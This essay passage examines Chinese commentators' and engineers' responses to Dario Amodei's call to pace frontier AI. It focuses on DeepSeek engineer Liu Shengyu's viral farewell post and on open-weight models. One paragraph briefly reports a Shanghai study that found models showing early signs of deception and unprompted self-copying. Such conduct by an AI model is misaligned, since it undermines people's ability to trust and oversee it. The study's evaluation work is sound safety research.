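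Many Chinese commentators find it easier to believe that Amodei has commercial or strategic motives than that he is sincere. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, describes explaining Amodei's views to a well-travelled Chinese man who had worked around AI for years. She told him that Amodei believes in liberal democracy, thinks AI will bring enormous power, and therefore wants democracies to control it. "It's this straightforward?" he asked, and could hardly believe there was nothing else. Zhang thinks political analysts in Beijing study company accounts and opinion polls to explain what American executives do, and look for signs of a coordinated plot against China. She doesn't consider these methods wrong, but says analysts who use them often miss how deeply some Americans believe what they say and how much they disagree with one another.

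Her explanation fits the replies to Amodei. He had repeatedly stated his political reason since 2024, but Liu and Xiao both ignored it and discussed valuations and market share instead. Neither could easily have discussed in Global Times whether democracies are right to fear the party, so they may have kept silent as much out of caution as disbelief. Others were less restrained about Anthropic itself, including a DeepSeek researcher whose blog post went viral that week.

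### The summit and the months after it

The White House and Beijing were already preparing to discuss AI when Amodei published. Reuters reported that officials from the two countries planned talks in mid-September on the safety of the most advanced systems, before Trump and Xi Jinping met on the 24th. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) found that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda. Altman, who had endorsed the slowdown, was reportedly going to the state dinner.

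The dialogue on superintelligence and the incident channel that came out of the visit are good evidence against the claim that restrictions make cooperation impossible. Global Times had called it a delusion to contain China and discuss global AI safety at the same time. Within two weeks, Beijing had agreed to discuss AI safety with a government that still restricted chip exports to China.

The summit gives Amodei's argument only limited support. Anthropic had argued that a lead of a year or two would help bring about such talks, but Beijing agreed to them when the lead was only months. The talks also fall far short of his third step. A channel for reporting incidents lets each government learn about the other's accidents and could help prevent a panic if a swarm of agents crossed a border. It doesn't make anyone train models more slowly, and neither government promised to slow training.

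State media continued to criticise American motives. The experts in Global Times accused both those who supported a slowdown and those who opposed it of containing China, which left no American position that would count as sincere. Official writing about AI itself showed more concern. Even before the essay, the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, had called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI's "security risks", a phrase that in Chinese would also cover safety. Qiushi's November warning about an intelligence explosion is close to Amodei's first reason for slowing down, though Qiushi did not call for a slowdown.

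No Chinese official, newspaper or scholar named here welcomed the slowdown that Amodei proposed. Unnamed policy figures came closest, telling Sheehan and Zhuang that they were interested in slowing the most advanced AI. Because they are anonymous, we can't tell how many there are or whether they influence the leadership. Their anonymity also suggests that support for a slowdown was hard to express in public while the best-known proposal for one included a plan to keep China behind.

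Amodei returned to the subject in November with "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", which is mostly about what American law should require. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists Amodei's five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. None of these is a measure against China. Such a law would bind American companies first, and Chinese officials could judge that slowdown separately from the chip controls.

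## Chinese AI engineers on Anthropic

Many Chinese engineers use Claude every day, and a few have worked for Anthropic. Yao Shunyu (姚顺宇), a physicist trained at Tsinghua and Stanford, joined in October 2024 and worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He left for Google DeepMind in September 2025, the month Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies. Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics) (姚顺宇)* (2026) lists Anthropic's anti-China stance as his reason for leaving.

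Yao gave it less weight in a post on his personal blog that October. He attributed about 40% of his decision to Anthropic's anti-China statements. He objected above all to a recent one that called China an adversarial nation, though he thought most people at Anthropic would disagree with it. He said the other 60% involved internal matters he couldn't discuss.

Yao joined Anthropic in the month Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", which proposed keeping chips from adversaries, and he stayed for more than seven months after Amodei's essay on DeepSeek. He could evidently work for a company whose chief executive held these views, at least until it called China "adversarial" in an official announcement. His next employer was also American, so his quarrel was with Anthropic in particular. Few engineers are as free to say such things. Yao says he criticises whomever he likes because he has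 no mentor or old friends in the industry.

### A DeepSeek engineer's farewell to his craft

A much angrier criticism came from Liu Shengyu (刘胜与), who joined DeepSeek in Hangzhou in April 2025. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek工程师发文引热议，算子天才也在思考“转业”* (2026), he had turned down doctoral places at Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. Liu writes kernels, the small programs that each run one step of a model's calculations on a graphics chip. A better kernel gets more work out of the same chip, which matters a great deal to a company that can't buy all the chips it wants.

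Liu published "I Have to Bury My Talent in Yesterday" (我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天) on his WeChat account just after midnight on 14 September 2026. Amodei had called for a slowdown two days earlier, and four days earlier Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of secretly passing its customers' conversations to Claude. Liu mentions neither. His post is mostly about losing work he loves. 龙 reprinted it for Wallstreetcn in *DeepSeek核心工程师长文刷屏*.

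Liu writes that a year earlier, AI could look up documents for him and find bugs. Now it can read the chip's lowest-level code, measure where each instruction stalls, and improve a kernel by itself. He expects it to equal him within six months to a year. He compares himself to a master knitter who enjoys his work until someone invents a knitting machine. Once all his neighbours have machines, the knitter will still be better than them, but the pleasure will be gone. Liu thinks he will still have a job directing AI agents, as what he calls a "mecha pilot".

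His own skill brings that day closer, because faster kernels speed up the training of the models that will replace him. He keeps going partly because he enjoys the work and partly because other companies' models would improve even if he stopped, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too", in Zhang's translation. Amodei reasoned in almost the same way in January, when he thought a slowdown was impossible because autocracies would carry on.

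Liu had no wish to help Amodei, but his account also supports Amodei's first reason for changing his mind, that AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI, a process Amodei wanted to slow. In a footnote, Liu credits another part of the same DeepSeek model to his colleagues "and their AI agents".

#### Communism or "Cyberpunk 2077"

Liu concludes that society may move towards one of two extremes. One is communism, in which production grows enormously and people live much better. The other is the world of "Cyberpunk 2077", a video game set in a city that giant corporations dominate. In that future, a few technology companies would control most resources, and only a tiny minority could use the best AI. People would need the best AI to rise in society, so those without it could never rise far enough to get it.

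He asks readers to guess which future they would get if Anthropic had the most advanced AI forever. He doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply it openly and cheaply to everyone, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it. He writes that this would, "to put it dramatically", be as serious as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies". He says he stays at DeepSeek because it publishes powerful, cheap models, which may pull the world back a little from 2077.

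Zhang calls the comparison with Hitler abhorrent and notes that Amodei's mother is Jewish. She suspects Liu thought it was a fair reply to Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system. The comparison is also bad on its merits, since nothing Anthropic has done resembles what Hitler did.

The analogy also works against Liu's own proposal. The Allies did not publish the design of their atomic bomb in response to the danger of a German one. If advanced AI is as dangerous as an atomic bomb, making it cheaply available to everyone is a strange remedy. Liu probably meant only that the wrong people would have great power, in which case the analogy adds little beyond an insult to them.

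### How the post spread

Liu's post was read more than 100,000 times on WeChat, topped Zhihu's list of popular topics and set off arguments on X, according to *DeepSeek 刘胜与 《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》文章引热议* (杨, 2026). Few articles in Duff's study had an audience that large.

Zhang reports sympathetic coverage in Huxiu, 36Kr and the state-owned financial outlet Yicai. Huxiu republished both the post and a later clarification by Liu. Yicai's reporter, 刘 (2026), sympathized only with Liu's worries about work in *DeepSeek工程师也有AI焦虑*. The article adds figures on how much code AI now writes at Google, but does not mention Anthropic, communism, "Cyberpunk 2077" or Hitler.

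A financial blog on Phoenix's news site toned down the post's ending in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek算子负责人：《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》* (2026). Its summary says Liu distrusts "certain foreign AI companies" and replaces Hitler with "extreme forces". The blog also reproduces the whole post as an image, so readers could still find the original words.

These edits make it less clear that self-censorship explains why Chinese outlets cut references to China from Amodei's essays. Liu attacks an American company that the Communist Party also dislikes, yet editors still left out the attack. They may have been wary of a casual remark about communism or a comparison with Hitler. They may also have thought their readers cared more about jobs, which would make reader interest a stronger explanation for some of the earlier omissions too.

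Other outlets made the post more political than it was. Guancha asked in its headline whether Liu was hitting back at Anthropic, and quoted a commenter who thought Chinese models had begun a counterattack, led by an engineer instead of a public relations department. The article, which NetEase (网易) republished as *DeepSeek算子负责人长文引爆网络，《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》是在反击Anthropic吗* (2026), also connected Liu's views with reports that Nvidia and Palantir had decided to restrict their staff's use of Claude because Anthropic keeps users' prompts.

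DoNews' *“我希望革我自己命的人是我自己”，DeepSeek工程师拥抱AI加速恐惧* went furthest, saying that Liu savaged the "slowdown consensus" of Amodei and Altman, and that slowing down protects the leader but is suicide for a pursuer. Liu did not write this. The column calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does badly by stopping alone. But both sides in a prisoner's dilemma do better if they can make a binding agreement to stop, and Amodei proposed seeking such agreements. Liu's remarks about the arms race explain why one engineer or company can't usefully stop alone, but he doesn't discuss whether everyone could stop together.

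The South Korean outlet iNews24 put the Hitler comparison in its headline and mistakenly listed DeepSeek among the few companies Liu feared would control AI. The mistake still raises a question Liu should have answered.

#### Liu's clarification

Liu published his clarification on the evening of 15 September. In the version republished by 虎嗅网, he wrote that he had wanted to say goodbye to writing kernels by hand, and that the last part of the post was a few stray thoughts in which he criticised, in passing, a company he had long disliked. He said the views were his own and not his employer's. He complained that people on Xiaohongshu were calling the post DeepSeek's counterattack and that foreigners were trading insults over the word "communism".

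He retracted nothing and still believed his argument about the two futures. He hoped DeepSeek or another open company would build the most powerful AI before "certain companies" did.

Liu was less convincing about one detail. In the original post, he had broken off his description of communism, saying he was worried it wouldn't get past the censors. He now explained that he had felt too ignorant to judge communism, and was annoyed that people had read the remark as a comment on Chinese censorship. He may have been using a familiar joke to escape a subject he knew little about, but someone writing on WeChat could hardly have given any other explanation. The remark is missing from the text Wallstreetcn printed, where asterisks also hide parts of the words for Hitler and the atomic bomb. Either Liu or an editor could have made these changes.

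DeepSeek did not comment publicly. The post was still available on 18 September, and Zhang writes that the company had not asked Liu to remove it, so DeepSeek tolerated Liu's opinion without publicly endorsing it.

### Have Chinese engineers turned against Anthropic?

Zhang found that the comments on Zhihu, Xiaohongshu and the post itself were overwhelmingly supportive. People praised DeepSeek's "inclusive vision", called Amodei's warnings alarmist, and described Anthropic as "techno-fascist" and "barely human".

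Zhang treats this as a sign of a wider change. She argues that Chinese technologists were never as suspicious of American motives as the political analysts in Beijing were. They grew up in an international profession and thought their American colleagues shared their hopes for technology and their practical attitude to business. Now they are finding that some of those colleagues see themselves as fighting a new Cold War, and Zhang describes the Chinese reaction as "furious — and, increasingly, radical". She thinks they are starting to conclude that hostility to China is the American AI community's only motive.

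Yao's departure fits this account well, because he had joined the American side of the profession and objected to how his employer described his country. The disappointment with Amodei in engineers' WeChat groups in early 2025 also fits, because it implies that they had expected better of him.

Liu's post, which prompted Zhang's article, is weaker evidence for it. Liu distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI because they are companies that might keep the best AI for a few people, and many Americans have written the same thing. His conclusion contains no complaint that Americans are against China, and he doesn't mention chip controls or the ban on Chinese-controlled customers. The supportive comments are also hard to interpret, since Liu noticed that many readers were responding to his nostalgia. The people Zhang cites are those angry or moved enough to comment on a policed platform.

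A study by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory is better evidence against a general split over AI risk. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, described it in *Import AI 422* in July 2025. The researchers studied about 20 Chinese and Western models and found that models had become good enough to pose some risk of helping people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and were showing early signs of deception and of copying themselves without human help. Reasoning models were more capable and therefore less safe. Clark took the study to mean that China cares about the same risks as Western laboratories.

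The China Media Project, which published Colville's warning about the two meanings of *anquan*, cites Clark's article as an example of a belief that "deserves caution". The caution is fair for official pledges, but the Shanghai researchers tested for weapons knowledge and deception, which is clearly different from censorship. Their study shows that some Chinese scientists, though not necessarily the government, take Amodei's technical worries seriously.

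DeepSeek's staff have also expressed worry in public. In November 2025, senior researcher Chen Deli broke the company's long silence to say that he viewed AI's possible effect on society negatively, Gizmodo reported. His main concern was employment. In *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, Thorbecke (2025) thought the warning worth hearing partly because Beijing had spent years trying to suppress discussion of the subject. Liu expects AI to learn to improve itself, and writes that humans have never hesitated to destroy themselves. Liu and Amodei disagree much more about who should have advanced AI than about how powerful it will be.

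No well-known Chinese engineer appears to have publicly defended Anthropic's policy on China, but doing so is risky, so it is hard to tell what their silence means. Many engineers have continued to use Claude despite the policy, but this shows only that they think it is a good product. The friendly Chinese coverage of Amodei's January essay shows that not everyone was hostile eight months before Liu's post. But most of this coverage left out what he said about China, so it is consistent with Zhang's view that engineers turn against him when they learn what he thinks of their country.

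### Two fears of concentrated power

Liu and Amodei both fear that advanced AI could give a small group power over everyone else, and that the group's advantage could sustain itself. Liu fears that only people who already have the best AI will be able to rise, while Amodei fears that a country with the best AI will use it to build better AI and stay ahead. Amodei shares Liu's suspicion of AI companies, though he considers governments a greater threat.

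Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, whereas Liu describes a world run by corporations and says nothing about what a state might do with advanced AI, including the Chinese state, to which DeepSeek answers. Earlier in the post he asks whether power will matter more than skill or intelligence in future, but he leaves the question open. He could not safely have discussed the party's power in a WeChat post, so we can infer little from the omission about what he thinks. It still weakens his argument, because a government with police and an army can do more harm with AI than a company that overcharges for it.

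Amodei's position also has a weakness when seen from Hangzhou. He says that the democracies will share AI's benefits and that American companies are safer holders of the technology, but Anthropic won't sell Claude to Liu's employer because of that company's ownership. Liu's picture of a few people using the best AI while everyone else makes do with something weaker is exaggerated as a forecast about all humanity, but it fairly describes what Amodei wants for Chinese AI companies, at least for some years.

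Liu hopes that an open company will get to the most powerful AI first. His argument has the same form as Amodei's, in that each wants the side he trusts to win the race and expects it to treat the losers well, but Liu's side is supposed to give its lead away.

#### What open models can prevent

An open-weight model protects people from some kinds of concentrated power. Once a company has published the weights, it can't take them back, raise the price or refuse customers because of their nationality. Several businesses can run the same model and compete to offer it cheaply. In June 2026 Washington in effect withdrew Anthropic's newest models, which no government could do to a model already on thousands of hard drives. Publishing the weights therefore binds a company more firmly than a promise to behave well, which is an advantage over Amodei's approach.

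Open models can also help fulfill Amodei's own hope that uncensored AI will help individuals undermine repressive governments. Claude can't easily do that in China, but anyone can retrain an open model. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors.

Retraining can also remove a model's refusal to help with weapons, and nobody can recall a dangerous open model. Open release also helps a government that wants to read everyone's messages, because its security ministry can download a model as easily as a dissident can and has far more chips to run it on.

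The biggest weakness in Liu's argument is that it doesn't account for chips. Suppose a hospital with 16 suitable chips and a bank with 16,000 download the same free weights. Both get AI of the same quality, but the bank can run about a thousand times as many copies and, if AI does most of the valuable work, get about a thousand times as much done. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in the summer of 2026 that the real gap between China and the United States was in computing power, not talent, according to 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*. If so, computing power will also separate rich users from poor ones after everyone has the weights.

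#### Who controls DeepSeek

Publishing one model doesn't oblige a company to publish the next. Liang told the same investors that DeepSeek did not exist to maximise profit, and that its vision had never been written down. Users who want its future models are therefore relying on Liang's intentions. 虎嗅网's *Deepseek，慌啥子嘛* (2026) reports that he still held about 75% of the company in November, after a second round of investment worth 100 billion yuan. Investors put their money in through special-purpose companies, which helps him keep control.

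Liang may well deserve the trust. If investors had more votes, they might press him to close the models and charge more. But he has already changed his plans once. He used to say that DeepSeek would not raise money, list its shares or commercialise its work. By November 2026 the company had raised outside money twice, and Chinese media reported that it was preparing to sell shares in Shanghai.

In July Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, made the argument for openness in national terms. He praised Liang and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, for creating a balance against American hegemony, and wrote that the world of AI should be truly democratic. Strong Chinese open models do make it harder for one country to dominate, but even if China and the United States were evenly matched, a few people in each could hold all the power. Hu also complained that OpenAI had begun as a public-interest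 organisation and become a closed, profit-seeking one. The criticism is reasonable, and OpenAI's change is also the best-known example of what could happen to DeepSeek.

Open release also makes the race harder to slow. A company that publishes its best model loses much of its lead over rivals, and with it the time Amodei wants for safety work. Liu could answer that a lead is worth little to the public if the leading company uses it only to get richer. But although he calls the race cruel, he offers no way to end it. If DeepSeek built the most powerful AI first, his hopes would depend on Liang publishing it when secrecy would be most valuable.
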